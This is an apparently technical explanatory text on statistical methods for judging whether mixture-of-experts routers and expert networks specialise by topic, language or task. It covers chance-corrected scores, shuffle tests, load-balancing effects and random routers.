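The match is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so identifying one of four equally common operations takes two bits. The operations in the arithmetic table are almost equally common, so the uncertainty about which one applies is 2.00 bits. Knowing which rule the selector picked removes 1.36 bits of that uncertainty. Rule 2 accounts for most of the rest, 0.44 of the remaining 0.64 bits.

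Mutual information improves on purity because it gives a collapsed selector a score of zero. In the blocks example, the original selector scores 0.19 bits out of a possible 0.44 and the collapsed one scores zero, although their purity is the same. But mutual information shares purity's other weakness, which is that splitting rules never lowers the score and using one rule per example maximises it. A common remedy is to divide mutual information by the average of the entropy of the situations (the number of bits needed to identify the situation) and the entropy of the rules (the number needed to identify the rule). Using many rules raises the entropy of the rules and so lowers the score. For the arithmetic table, this normalised score is 0.66.

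Mutual information is easier to interpret alongside its maximum. The figure for the stacked blocks gives the chance of updating or not updating each block, which amounts to 0.16 bits of information about a block's position. Fully identifying one of three equally common positions would take 1.58 bits, though with only two columns the value couldn't have exceeded 1. For a language model, *Elastic MoE* (2025) measured the mutual information between expert selection and task type (maths, common sense or coding). It was 0.047 with standard training and a third higher, 0.063, with the paper's own method, but both values are only a few per cent of the maximum. A few experts could still be strongly specialised, because the measure averages over all of them.

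The adjusted Rand index takes another route and looks at pairs of examples. The 2,000 arithmetic examples form 1,999,000 pairs. The rules and the operations agree on a pair if the two examples share both a rule and an operation, or share neither. They agree on 85.9 per cent of pairs, which sounds impressive. But most pairs involve different operations and different rules anyway, so randomly reassigning the rules, with the same totals, would give 62.8 per cent agreement on average. The adjusted index rescales the result so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

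$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}} = \frac{0.859 - 0.628}{1 - 0.628} \approx 0.62.$$

To calculate the expected agreement, let $A = \sum_s \binom{a_s}{2}$ be the number of pairs with the same operation, $B = \sum_r \binom{b_r}{2}$ the number with the same rule, and $T = \binom{N}{2}$ the total number of pairs. By chance alone, we would expect $AB/T$ pairs to share both, so the expected agreement is $1 + (2AB/T - A - B)/T$.

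This index is hard on duplicate rules. Suppose that a network has eight rules and divides each of four equally common operations evenly between two of them, with no errors at all. Its adjusted Rand index is 0.60, slightly worse than that of the messy arithmetic table. The following table compares all the scores for this network and three others, each with 2,000 examples:

| | Arithmetic network | One rule for everything | Two pure rules per operation | One rule per example |
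|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 81.5% | 26% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Weighted purity | 86.5% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Unweighted purity | 89.1% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1.36 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.66 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.62 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Mutual information needs a correction for chance too. With $R$ rules, $S$ situations and $N$ independent picks, a selector that ignores the situation will still appear to supply about

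$$\frac{(R-1)(S-1)}{2N \ln 2}$$

bits on average. This is only 0.004 bits for the arithmetic table, but 0.04 for a table with 64 experts, ten topics and 10,000 picks. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, point out that this baseline isn't constant and derive an adjusted version. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend the adjusted Rand index when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and adjusted mutual information when they are unequal and some are small. By that advice the former suits the four arithmetic operations, while the latter would usually suit topics in text from the web.

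Matching and the adjusted Rand index also assume that each example has exactly one rule. They don't directly apply when a router picks several experts for each token, though researchers can still calculate purity and mutual information from the individual picks.

### Comparing a score with shuffled labels

A correction for chance removes the average effect of luck. To test whether luck could explain a particular score, an analyst can keep the network's rule choices fixed, shuffle the situation labels among the examples, and recalculate the score. After many shuffles, the p-value is roughly the fraction of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original score.

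Here is an invented example small enough to work out exactly. A network with two rules processes 12 video clips, of which six contain a collision, and uses one rule for each clip:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 5 | 1 |
| No collision | 1 | 5 |

One-to-one matching gives 10 out of 12 clips, or 83 per cent. Six collision labels can be distributed among 12 clips in 924 ways, and 37 of these give Rule A at least five collisions. This suggests a p-value of 37/924, or 0.04, below the conventional limit of 0.05.

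But nobody predicted that Rule A would be the collision rule. If Rule B had taken five of the collisions, the analyst would have called Rule B the collision rule instead. A fair test therefore has to find the best pairing again after every shuffle. Then 74 of the 924 arrangements do at least as well as the real one, and the p-value is 0.08. The average score under shuffling is 61 per cent rather than 50 per cent, because the test picks the best pairing for each shuffle.

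For larger tables, the analyst takes a random sample of shuffles. If $B$ is their number, $T_b$ the score of shuffle $b$ and $T$ the real score, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1s control the rate of false alarms and prevent the p-value from being zero. The lowest possible value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

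A low p-value doesn't mean that the match is strong. For example, *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) tests a classifier that guesses which of ten digits a brain recording corresponds to. The researchers shuffled 1,000 labels 100,000 times while holding the guesses fixed. The median accuracy was 10.0 per cent, and only one shuffle in a hundred exceeded 12.2 per cent. A classifier with 13 per cent accuracy would therefore pass the test easily but still be wrong most of the time. Similarly, shuffling the arithmetic labels would give matching scores of about 25 per cent. The real score of 81.5 per cent is far above chance, but so is 30 per cent, which would not show that the rules are cleanly divided among the situations.

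Reporting an interval as well is therefore useful. Didolkar and colleagues generated their 2,000 test examples separately, so we can reasonably treat the picks as independent. The 95 per cent interval for one-to-one matching then runs from about 80 to 83 per cent. For the purity of Rule 4, which has only 115 picks, it runs from about 79 to 91 per cent. These intervals describe how the same trained network would do on new examples, but not how it would do if it were trained again.

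### Picks that come in groups

Now suppose that each of the 12 clips has 30 frames and that the network picks a rule for every frame but keeps the same one throughout a clip. The table becomes 150, 30, 30 and 150. If an analyst shuffles the labels of the 360 frames separately, the count of 150 is more than 12 standard deviations above its expected value of 90, and the p-value is effectively zero. But the correct p-value is still 0.08, because there are still only 12 clips and the extra frames repeat the same information.

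The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole clips. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) does something similar for classifiers by shuffling labels between whole buckets of data. The number of groups then limits how low the p-value can be. With six clips, three of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and two of them give a perfect match, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10.

The stacked blocks need a slightly different shuffle. Each stack has a top, a middle and a bottom block, each predicted over 15 frames, so one stack can add 45 picks to the table. These picks aren't independent, because a block that is falling in one frame is probably falling in the next, and the blocks push each other. A suitable test would shuffle the three position labels within each stack and keep all of a block's picks together. Didolkar and colleagues report only the probabilities, so a reader can't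 run this test or calculate an interval.

For language models the effect can be enormous. Falke and colleagues train on sequences of 8,192 tokens, each from a single domain. A batch of 64 sequences has more than half a million tokens but only 64 separately chosen pieces of text. If $m$ tokens share a sequence and any two of their picks have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an expert's share is larger than independence would imply by a factor of

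$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With a correlation of just 0.01 this factor is 83, and the half-million tokens are worth about 6,300 independent ones.

An analyst can get a realistic interval by drawing whole documents at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, then building a new table from them and recalculating the score. The spread of scores over many repetitions gives the interval. The analyst can also count each document or image only once. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) does this for a model that divides images into patches. It treats an expert as active for an image if it receives at least a set number of the image's patches, and links the expert to a class of objects if it is active for at least 60 per cent of the images in that class. An image with hundreds of similar patches then has no more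 influence than any other.

### Many rules and many categories

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The scanner measured so many spots that some were bound to match the photographs by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a similar test on a language model with random parameters. Some of the model's internal activity correlates with whether a film review is positive, with p-values below 0.05, as long as the analysis doesn't correct for the number of correlations tested.

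Selection tables can lead to the same mistake. With 64 experts and ten topics there are 640 cells, and if the router ignored topics, about 32 cells would still be significant at the 0.05 level. An analyst who named experts based on those 32 cells would have a plausible-looking list of specialists that was due to chance.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests. With 640 cells, each would need a p-value below 0.00008, which takes at least 12,799 shuffles to reach. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and accepts that result and all those before it. This aims to keep false discoveries to about 5 per cent of accepted results. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) uses this procedure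 to test the components of a different kind of network, with 100 shuffles for each. Here, 100 shuffles would be too few unless at least 127 of the 640 cells reached the lowest possible p-value.

A third method is to record the highest score anywhere in the table after each shuffle and accept only the cells that beat nearly all of these maxima. This accounts for the dependence between cells, which exists because a token that goes to one expert can't use the same place for another.

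Some scoring methods label experts as specialists without testing whether any specialists exist. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* sets its threshold so that a chosen number of experts pass, so shuffled labels would yield the same number. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* uses a fixed threshold and finds 2,768 experts for maths, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for satellite and aerial images in one model. But these numbers fall smoothly as the threshold rises, so there is no obvious gap between specialists and the rest. Rarely used experts can also look specialised merely because their samples are small. To correct for this, Herbst and colleagues simulate the score each expert would get from the same number of tokens drawn at random from the layer's average mix, and subtract it from the real score.

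The choice of categories is harder to correct for, because researchers usually report only the categories they kept. If an analyst tries topics, then parts of speech, then punctuation, and reports whichever gives the neatest table, the p-value for that table is too low by an unknown amount. Finer categories can also change an expert's score. Herbst and colleagues sorted a model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters, and one expert's score for the tokens it received rose from 0.012 with the coarsest clusters to 0.065 with the finest.

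The best protection is to fix the categories before looking at the picks, as in the arithmetic task. If the categories have to come from the data, researchers can find them in one set of texts and test them on another. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) used one set to find experts with more than their expected share of the neurons specific to a domain. It then checked on separate texts whether the router favoured those experts for that domain over others. The median rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model and domain.

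## Could the same pattern appear without meaningful rules?

If a selection table has high purity and passes a test with shuffled labels, the match between rules and situations is probably not due to chance, but it can still come from something other than the rules. The selector's inputs may already differ between the situations. Training may push the counts towards or away from a neat pattern, regardless of what the rules have learned. The named situation may also stand in for something simpler, such as which words a text contains.

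### Similar inputs get similar scores

Let $P$ be the router's matrix and $h$ a token's hidden state, the vector that represents the token at that layer. A fixed matrix can stretch the difference between two vectors only by a limited factor, so two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Proposition 1 of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* makes this precise. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the few directions that account for most of the hidden states' size. For any two hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$,

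$$\|P h_i - P h_j\| \le \|P\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|.$$

The proof separates the difference between the states into a part inside those directions and a part outside, multiplies each part by $P$, and applies the triangle inequality. If the part outside is small, as the team found in the models it tested, the first term makes up nearly all of the bound, so two states that are close in the main directions have close scores for every expert.

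Under this bound, very different states can still get similar scores, because a router discards most of its input. A router that turns 2,048 numbers into 32 scores ignores at least 2,016 directions in that input. The team compared all pairs of tokens from 16 texts in the middle layer of five models, and the plots are triangular. Tokens with close states always had close scores, while tokens with distant states could have close or distant scores. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the proposition and the plots support only "sufficient".

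The bound also applies to scores, whereas a selection table counts picks. Two tokens with almost equal scores can get different experts if the cut-off falls between those scores. When the team kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions, the top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens. The main layout of the hidden states therefore explains a token's top-ranked expert better than those near the cut-off, but a plain count weights them equally.

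Here is an invented example of how a router can produce a perfect table before anything has learned a rule. Suppose that hidden states have two dimensions, and that tokens from recipes cluster around (3, 1) and tokens from football reports around (−1, 3). The router's four numbers are random: (0.5, −0.2) for Expert 1 and (0.1, 0.4) for Expert 2. The scores at the centres of the clusters are:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
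|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Football reports | −1.1 | 1.1 |

If every token lies within 0.8 of its centre, all the recipe tokens go to Expert 1 and all the football tokens go to Expert 2. Purity is then 100 per cent, which shuffled labels would almost never match. The experts could still contain random numbers or be exact copies of each other.

A router with random weights will often send the two centres to different experts. The centres are at right angles, so if the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the scores at one centre are independent of the scores at the other. The chance that the same expert scores highest at both centres is then one divided by the number of experts. A random router separates the centres half the time with two experts, three quarters of the time with four, and 98 per cent of the time with 64.

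The same router also shows why the bound has no converse. A token at (30, 19) is far from the recipes, but its scores are 11.2 and 10.6, so it also goes to Expert 1. Both scores are 9.9 higher than at the recipes' centre, so the difference between them is the same.

The stacked blocks may be an example of the pattern appearing without meaningful rules, because their table could reflect height instead of motion. Suppose one direction in the slot's vector records height, and the selector's preference for updating the slot rises in proportion to it. With the selection noise on, the log-odds of an update would then be evenly spaced for three evenly spaced blocks. Given the published rates for the top and bottom blocks, the middle block's rate should be 59 per cent, and the published figure is 62. This is a weak test, since many explanations would put the middle block's rate between the other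 two.

The geometric account also explains why large models use different experts for different domains. The team compared pairs of texts drawn from 100 general web texts and 100 mathematical ones. Texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and mixed pairs tended to have less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. This alone would produce differences in a table of experts by domain.

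### Same question, different experts

The link between routing and subject matter gets weaker at a finer level. The same team recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 questions from a mathematics competition, HMMT February 2025. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that covered 80 per cent of the selections. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

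Routing overlapped by about 60 per cent between different models' solutions to the same question, and by about the same amount between one model's solutions to different questions. The overlap was much higher between repeated attempts at one question by one model. So the model that wrote a solution affected the routing about as much as the question did.

An overlap of 60 per cent is not especially high, since two random sets that each contained three quarters of the experts would overlap by that much on average. The comparison doesn't fully support the paper's summary that overlap for the same question is no higher than for "entirely different questions", because the pairs with different questions had the same author and probably a similar style. A fairer baseline would change both the question and the author. All the texts were also competition mathematics, so the result can't show whether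 routing distinguishes mathematics from other subjects. It is evidence against claims about finer categories, such as an expert for a particular kind of problem.

A second test compared expert use while the model read a prompt with expert use while it wrote the answer. The team gave Ling-mini, a model tuned to follow instructions, pairs of requests that differed in one respect. They asked it to explain two concepts in the same style, to explain one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and to solve competition problems in different languages. While the model read the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. While it wrote the answers, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and expert use during the prompt did not predict which would happen. These are only a few examples, but they show that a table made from prompts can miss differences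 that appear in the answers.

The third and oddest result comes from the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. In those layers, the model used almost exactly the same experts for a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon. To see how general this was, the team found the 12 experts the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph and removed the other 20 from the last two layers. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers, so the removed experts mattered for the answers.

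The team attributes this to late layers representing what the model is about to write more than what it has just read. This model begins its answers with much the same stock phrases whatever the question, so its late hidden states become similar before it starts writing. Consistent with this, the effect was weaker without the special formatting that marks a conversation, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning showed no comparable collapse. Sorting these picks by the subject of the prompt may therefore be a mistake for the late layers, where the category "about to begin an answer" might fit better.

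### How load balancing shapes the table

Load balancing affects which differences between hidden states the router can use. Proposition 2 of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* analyses a simplified case in which each hidden state is the sum of a part $\mu$ that all the tokens share and a part that differs between tokens and averages to zero. If the scores are small, the average weight that the router gives to expert $e$ is approximately

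$$\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{E}\,(s_e - \bar{s}),$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $s_e$ is the score that $\mu$ alone gives to expert $e$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of these scores. The weights are equal only if $\mu$ gives every expert the same score. Balancing therefore pushes the router to ignore whatever the tokens have in common. In the invented example, the step from (3, 1) to (30, 19) is in a direction that this router ignores.

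What the tokens have in common depends on which tokens the training procedure balances over. If they all come from one medical article, they probably share its medical subject. If they come from hundreds of documents, they share something more general, and the router can still use the subject.

The standard balancing penalty also depends on the span of text over which the system calculates it. Suppose a router sends all of a code document to Expert 1 and all of a poetry document of the same length to Expert 2. If the system calculates the penalty separately for each document, it is 2, the worst possible value, because each document uses only one expert, but if the system calculates it for both documents together, it is 1, the best possible value.

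Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demons in the Detail* that common training software calculated the balancing penalty over the few sequences on each device (a micro-batch) and then averaged the results. They trained language models of up to 43 billion parameters this way and compared them with models whose penalty covered a much larger batch. In the micro-batch models, each expert's selection frequency differed little between code, mathematics and literature, and none exceeded 0.15. Many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics in the models trained with the larger batch, which also predicted text better.

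The larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, and either could have helped. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues balanced over random samples the size of a micro-batch, drawn from the whole batch. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 for the full batch and clearly better than the 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches. The gain in prediction therefore came from variety, but the comparison did not measure specialisation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar contrast, in which a model that balanced over whole batches had more specialised experts than one with a penalty on each sequence.

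Falke and colleagues built their MoE Routing Testbed to measure this effect under controlled conditions. The training data are Wikipedia articles in eight languages (German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic), which mostly use different scripts. The standard model is small, with a single layer of 32 experts, enough for four per language. Each token is processed by four experts. An expert that ignored language would have a purity of about 12.5 per cent.

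The testbed also has a reference router, which sends tokens that are typical of a language to that language's four experts. Digits, punctuation and other tokens common to many languages can go to any expert. The team trained a classifier to guess the language from one token at a time, and treated as typical the half of the tokens that it classified correctly with the most confidence. The model with this reference router predicted text better than any model with a fully learned one. When the team sent every token to its language's experts, including digits and punctuation, the model predicted text worse than with learned routing. This suggests that a perfectly clean table isn't ideal, even when the categories are real.

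The team trained models in 98 configurations, using four balancing methods at various strengths, over spans of 1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 sequences. When the span was one sequence, any gain in purity came with a roughly proportional loss of expert utilisation. This makes sense because each sequence was in one language, so balancing pushed the router to spread Thai text over all 32 experts. With longer spans, models could have high purity and high utilisation at once. The balancing method mattered much less than the span. Another common practice, limiting how many tokens an expert may process and skipping the excess, also suppressed specialisation, because it penalises a router for sending a whole Thai sequence to the Thai experts.

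Longer spans also did better in a check on models 35 times larger, trained on ordinary text. That check measured prediction error and utilisation, not purity, so it supports the conclusion about specialisation only indirectly.

These results make tables from older models harder to interpret. For example, Lasy and colleagues recount that the developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, found little difference in routing between text sources such as scientific papers and code, and concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. Qiu and colleagues suggest that balancing over micro-batches partly explains such findings, while *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests that Mixtral's experts started as copies of one network. On either view, the table reflects how the developers trained Mixtral, and is weak evidence about whether experts in general can specialise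 by topic.

A neat table can also appear because training rewards it. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports diffuse routing after ordinary training, with or without load balancing. When the researchers added a term that rewarded routing by task, each task went mostly to one expert, so the resulting table largely reflects that term. Accuracy stayed about the same.

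*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) used a gentler constraint. During training, all the tokens in a document had to choose their experts from one shared pool, which could differ between documents. Nobody labelled the documents by topic. The researchers then grouped tokens by their routing and compared the groups with those of a standard model with the same architecture and data. The standard model's groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reports and US politics. The topics here do come from the data, but the constraint made the routing follow them instead of parts of speech.

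### Words, positions and lengths

The testbed's languages use different scripts, so a router could separate most of them by recognising individual tokens. The classifier that looked at one token at a time guessed the language correctly 79 per cent of the time. A router could therefore get a high purity score for languages even if its expert on Thai is only the one that receives tokens in Thai script.

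The same applies to topics. Suppose that a router assigns each word to one of 64 experts at random, and "court" goes to Expert 7. "Court" makes up 0.1 per cent of ordinary text and 2 per cent of legal text, while Expert 7's other words make up 1.5 per cent of both. Expert 7 then receives 1.6 per cent of ordinary text and 3.5 per cent of legal text, more than twice as much. With enough documents, this difference would pass any shuffle test, and an analyst might well call Expert 7 a legal expert, although its assigned words have nothing in common.

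Such routers exist. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the learned router with a fixed lookup table from words to experts. They trained models on online discussions, with one layer of 64 experts, and compared several ways of filling in the table:

| How the model selects an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (ordinary network) | 24.90 |
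| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Random expert for each word | 23.22 |
| Similar words share an expert | 23.90 |
| Similar words go to different experts | 23.17 |
| By position in the text | 25.07 |

Random assignment did better than the learned router, though the learned router won in some other settings, such as with a vocabulary of 268,000 words. More surprisingly, random assignment also did better than another fixed table that grouped similar words, even though such grouping would give the most intuitive table, with experts a person could easily name. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar words are the ones a model most needs to tell apart, so it helps to give them separate parameters. If so, dividing words among experts in an intuitive way may work poorly.

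The model in the last row selects experts by position. It predicted no better than a network without experts, even though its selection table for positions would be perfect. Any category that tends to occur at certain positions would show part of the same pattern. For example, if questions come at the start of a text and answers at the end, such a model would appear to have question experts and answer experts.

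Length can mislead in a similar way. The first token of a text often has an extreme hidden state, which showed up as outliers in the plots for *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. The first token makes up 5 per cent of a 20-token message but only 0.05 per cent of a 2,000-token article, so a comparison of chat messages with articles could attribute this difference to genre. In the same paper, repeating texts up to 12 times in a row made expert use increasingly similar across domains, although the repetition added no content.

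An analyst can test whether topic or vocabulary drives the choice of experts by comparing how the network routes the same word in different contexts. When the team put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage of code, gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts for it in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Herbst and colleagues describe a loosely similar progression, from experts that handle parts of words in early layers to experts for grammar and then for subjects such as patent law. Word identity is therefore a serious rival explanation for patterns in early layers, but a weaker one in later layers.

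### Selectors that never learn

Unlike a lookup table, the usual linear router responds to context. Other experiments keep this router but leave it at its random starting values while the rest of the network trains. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi tried this in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), using a small language model with four experts per layer. Perplexity on web text was 22.69 with the frozen router and 22.63 with a learned one. When they gave the router new random values at every training step, perplexity was 26.88, worse than the 26.20 of an ordinary network without experts.

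Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, went further and removed the router. Their model has eight experts per layer and uses eight of the 768 numbers in the hidden state directly as the scores. In predicting the last word of a passage, it had a perplexity of 18.9, compared with 19.3 with a learned router, 20.1 with a frozen random one, and 35.0 with fresh random scores each time.

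The experts in this model still had recognisable preferences, although the model has no trainable router parameters. Some received many punctuation marks, and others received function words, numbers or pieces of words. An analyst who saw only the selection table would probably conclude, wrongly, that the router had learned to recognise these categories.

An untrained selector may work so well because the hidden states contain enough structure that almost any fixed way of reading them gives a useful split. Alternatively, training may rearrange the hidden states to suit the selector. Mohamud and colleagues favour the second explanation, because a plot of the eight routing numbers shows clearer separation between experts than a plot of other numbers from the hidden state. This evidence is partly circular, since the routing numbers determine which expert each token gets, so tokens with different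 experts would look separated in that plot even if the numbers were random. Both explanations may well be true.

Training can also sharpen an accidental split between experts, through the same kind of feedback that leads routers to select some experts far more often than others. According to *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026), even mild differences between experts are enough to make the routing more decisive. A small random preference can therefore grow into a nearly pure table. The experts do differ by then, but the categories that divide them may depend heavily on the router's initial state.

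These results suggest comparing the trained router with random ones. An analyst could keep the situation labels, replace the trained router with many random matrices, and build a selection table from each. If the trained router's table is no purer than these, the layout of the hidden states is enough to explain it. Shuffling the labels can't test this, because it destroys the link between hidden states and situations that could make a random router's table look pure. The comparison isn't perfect, because the hidden states may have adapted to the trained router.

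For some systems there is a simpler check, which is to look at the table before training, as Parascandolo and Kilbertus's team did with the experts that repair images. (Their selector judges outputs, so the geometric account doesn't apply to it in the same way.)

### Inherited structure is still structure

Even if the router is random, an orderly table is evidence about how the network represents its inputs, much like a simple classifier that can read a category off the hidden states. A random router can separate recipes from football reports only if their hidden states differ, and in a trained network this difference is usually learned. The table is weaker evidence about the selector, and weaker still about the rules.

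But an expert that receives only recipes will adapt to recipes, however they were assigned to it. This would explain why a frozen random router works and fresh random routing doesn't, since only the first gives each expert a consistent kind of input to learn from. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves for an idealised model that experts can first become slightly better at different clusters of data, after which the router learns to send each cluster to the experts that suit it. In that setting, a good router should follow the layout of the inputs.

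Real models provide some evidence of such a fit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* linked experts to domains based on the experts' neurons. On new texts, these experts' share of the picks was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for the linked domain than for others, although they served several domains. This links the routing to something inside the experts, which a selection table alone can't do.

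Another apparent confirmation is less helpful, because a random linear router should pass the same test. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) summarised each expert by the 128 main directions of the hidden states it receives. They then measured how much of a new token's hidden state lay outside the directions of its selected experts, and repeated this for other experts with a similar load. In all 18 combinations of model and layer, the selected experts fitted the token better, and the other experts typically left 28 per cent more unexplained. But the directions come from the tokens that the router sent to each expert, and a random linear router would also tend to send a new token to experts that had received similar ones.

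Removing experts tests this more directly. Wang and colleagues kept only the 32 most relevant of 128 experts for each subject in a general knowledge test. EMO's score fell by about one percentage point, while the standard model's fell by about ten. With all their experts, the two models scored almost the same, 42.8 and 42.4 per cent. The standard model evidently contained about as much knowledge of these subjects, but it was spread over experts that a table of topics would not have identified.

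## Does a rule's name cover everything it is selected for?

An analyst who calls a component "the Spanish expert" usually means that the router sends Spanish text to it. A reader may take the name to mean that the expert handles little else. These are very different claims. Suppose that 2 per cent of a million tokens are Spanish, that the router sends 90 per cent of them to a certain expert, and that Spanish makes up 10 per cent of everything this expert receives:

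| | Expert selected | Expert not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish tokens | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Other tokens | 162,000 | 818,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 180,000 | 820,000 | 1,000,000 |

The link with Spanish is real, since the router selects this expert for only 17 per cent of non-Spanish tokens. But the name doesn't cover 162,000 of the expert's 180,000 selections. Those selections could be for computer code, or for a dozen unrelated things.

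### How experts get their names

The simplest way to name an expert is to use its most frequent situation in a selection table, but the table only includes situations the analyst thought to count. Many researchers therefore have a language model read examples and write the name.

Herbst and colleagues did this for hundreds of experts in three models. An expert can receive a token and still add almost nothing to the token's hidden state, so they ranked passages by the expert's largest contribution to any one token, measured as the router's weight multiplied by the length of the expert's output vector. A language model then read the top 20 passages, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely at those tokens, and wrote a one-sentence description.

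The strongest cases can all come from one theme even when the expert has many. Imagine an expert that receives 5,000 legal tokens and 95,000 others. The size of its contribution is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but the average is two standard deviations higher for legal tokens. On average, less than 1 per cent of the 20 largest contributions would come from the other tokens. A language model would call this a legal expert, but the name would cover only 5 per cent of the tokens it receives. Asking for a single sentence makes this worse, because it leaves little room for a second theme.

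The method is defensible if the expert's weaker contributions barely affect the model, because a name that ignores them leaves out little of importance. Checking this would require measuring what share of the expert's total contribution the name accounts for, which can't be done from the top 20 passages.

### One domain or many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues hold that each expert handles a collection of unrelated fine-grained features, a view they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. They call the alternative, that each expert handles one coherent domain, the domain specialisation hypothesis.

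Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so under either hypothesis an expert has to handle several. The hypotheses differ on whether these are related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated, such as anatomy, file names and herbs.

Lasy and colleagues give two arguments for the second account, one of which concerns interference. A network can use the same neurons for two features with little confusion if the features rarely occur together. Anatomy often occurs with diseases but rarely with file names, so pairing anatomy with file names in one expert may cause less interference. This fits a result from Roller and colleagues, whose model used fixed lookup tables and predicted text better when similar words went to different experts. But related inputs may need similar processing and could share parameters, and the argument doesn't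 establish which effect is larger.

The other argument is that balancing the load over only a few sequences pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts. The experiments on balancing showed that this applies less to models that balance over large, varied batches. The argument also doesn't establish how the experts divide a subject between them. Each expert could process one kind of token from every subject, such as verbs, and would then have a coherent speciality that isn't a topic.

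To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The one for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active on a typical token, depending on the version. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning.

For each expert $i$ and feature $f$, the team estimated $c_{if}$, the amount by which the feature raises the expert's score relative to the score it needs to be selected. They then compared the average positive effect on tokens that went to the expert with the average on tokens that didn't:

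$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ selected}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ not selected}\big].$$

They kept the 20 features with the highest values for each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They expected an expert's 20 features to fall into one cluster if the expert covered a single domain, and into many if the features were unrelated. The features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters per expert in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, a smaller open model.

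Twenty features placed at random in 50 equally large clusters would occupy

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The features that predict an expert are therefore somewhat related, but usually nowhere near a single theme. For one randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description covers bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

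### How much the cluster count can show

Expecting a single cluster is too strict for a broad domain, since medicine alone might fill several of the 50 clusters, with anatomy in one and drugs in another. If the clusters formed ten domains of five clusters each, an expert specialized in one domain would cover about five. Eleven clusters are more than two such domains contain, so the result counts against broad domain experts even by this looser standard.

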